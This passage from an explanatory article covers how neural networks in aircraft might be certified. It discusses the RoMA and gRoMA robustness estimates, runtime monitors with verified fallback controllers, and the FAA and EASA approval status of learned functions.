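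Levy and Perl propose a way to use fewer samples. The authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to cover. A method called RoMA then changes an input at random many times, each time recording the highest score the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would exceed a set threshold.

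This method works for a network of any size and doesn't require access to its weights. On small ACAS Xu networks, the estimates differed from exact results by less than 1 percent and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

The method depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. In a normal distribution, a probability of $10^{-9}$ corresponds to scores six standard deviations above the mean, but a sample of 1,000 scores rarely contains any more than four above it. A test of how well the curve fits such a sample therefore can't check the part that matters for a level A function. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores are not always normally distributed, and give language models with misspelled input as an example.

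A second method, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and bounds the error of the average with Hoeffding's inequality. The averaging step doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it takes about 18,000 inputs to get within 0.01 of the true average with 95 percent confidence, and would take about $2\times10^{18}$ to get within $10^{-9}$.

Both methods also assume that the random samples resemble the inputs the system will receive in operation. In a control loop, the policy's actions influence its next inputs, so inputs that are realistic for one policy may be unrealistic for another.

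### A monitor and a fallback controller

Engineers can also restrict what the network can do instead of proving it correct. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches the system and switches control to a simpler, verified controller before the learned one can cause harm. The monitor and the fallback controller can be ordinary programs, so DO-178C and tools such as Astrée already work for them.

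Cofer describes a demonstration in which a test aircraft had a neural planner and a backup planner for avoiding other aircraft. A monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft, assessed the plans and selected one. The scenarios included an intentionally defective network.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) moves part of the verification into the monitor. Nobody has verified the system's barrier certificate over the whole state space. At each observation, the monitor computes a region containing every state the system could reach in the near future, and verifies the certificate only there. This can take much less computation. A grid with 100 points along each of four dimensions has 100 million points, whereas a single path through the same space needs only about 100.

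The guarantee depends on timing. Suppose the monitor observes the system every $\tau$ seconds and the fallback needs a warning $h$ seconds ahead. The monitor must then verify the next

$$2\tau + h$$

seconds of motion and finish in less than $\tau$. With observations every 0.1 seconds and a warning time of 2 seconds, it has 0.1 seconds to verify the next 2.2.

The prediction must also contain everything the system can do, including the effects of wind and sensor errors, and the fallback must be able to keep the system safe from any state in which it may take over. An airplane can't stop in flight the way a ground vehicle often can on the road, so its fallback must be able to fly the airplane. Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated satellite approach, where the equations of motion are well known.

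The monitor can also raise false alarms. If the predicted region is too large, the monitor hands control to the fallback when the network is doing nothing wrong, and an engineer has no time to investigate. Frequent handovers would be safe with a good fallback but would remove most of the benefit of the learned controller.

Adding a monitor does not automatically lower the evidence required for the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower assurance level for a network just because it is one part of a larger system.

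### What has been approved

The clearest agreement so far concerns a Collins network that recommends cruise altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that takes much more computation. Collins and the FAA chose it as a trial because the pilot makes the decision and a failure would have only minor effects, which puts it at level D. Collins documented the network's design and operating domain, its training data and process, and test results against its requirements. The FAA accepted this as enough evidence in an issue paper that applies to several equipment standards, but Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report that a product with the network has been certified.

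At level D, DO-178C treats software largely as a black box, so a network's unreadable weights are a minor problem. Cofer suggests that simple networks with a few numerical inputs of known range could be certified up to level A, because engineers may be able to show that they have no unintended behavior. EASA's initial limits are stricter and exclude networks of any size from levels A and B.

Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that learned functions, including one that classifies runway signs, can fit existing processes up to level C. These demonstrations are not approvals. In Europe, EASA says it already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for one design. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's September 2026 overview lists no approved product.

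Research has moved on to more critical functions. The FAA's technical report *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) covers how to argue that a system at the same assurance level as an airliner's flight controls is safe. Neither authority has yet published a route to approval for a learned function at that level.
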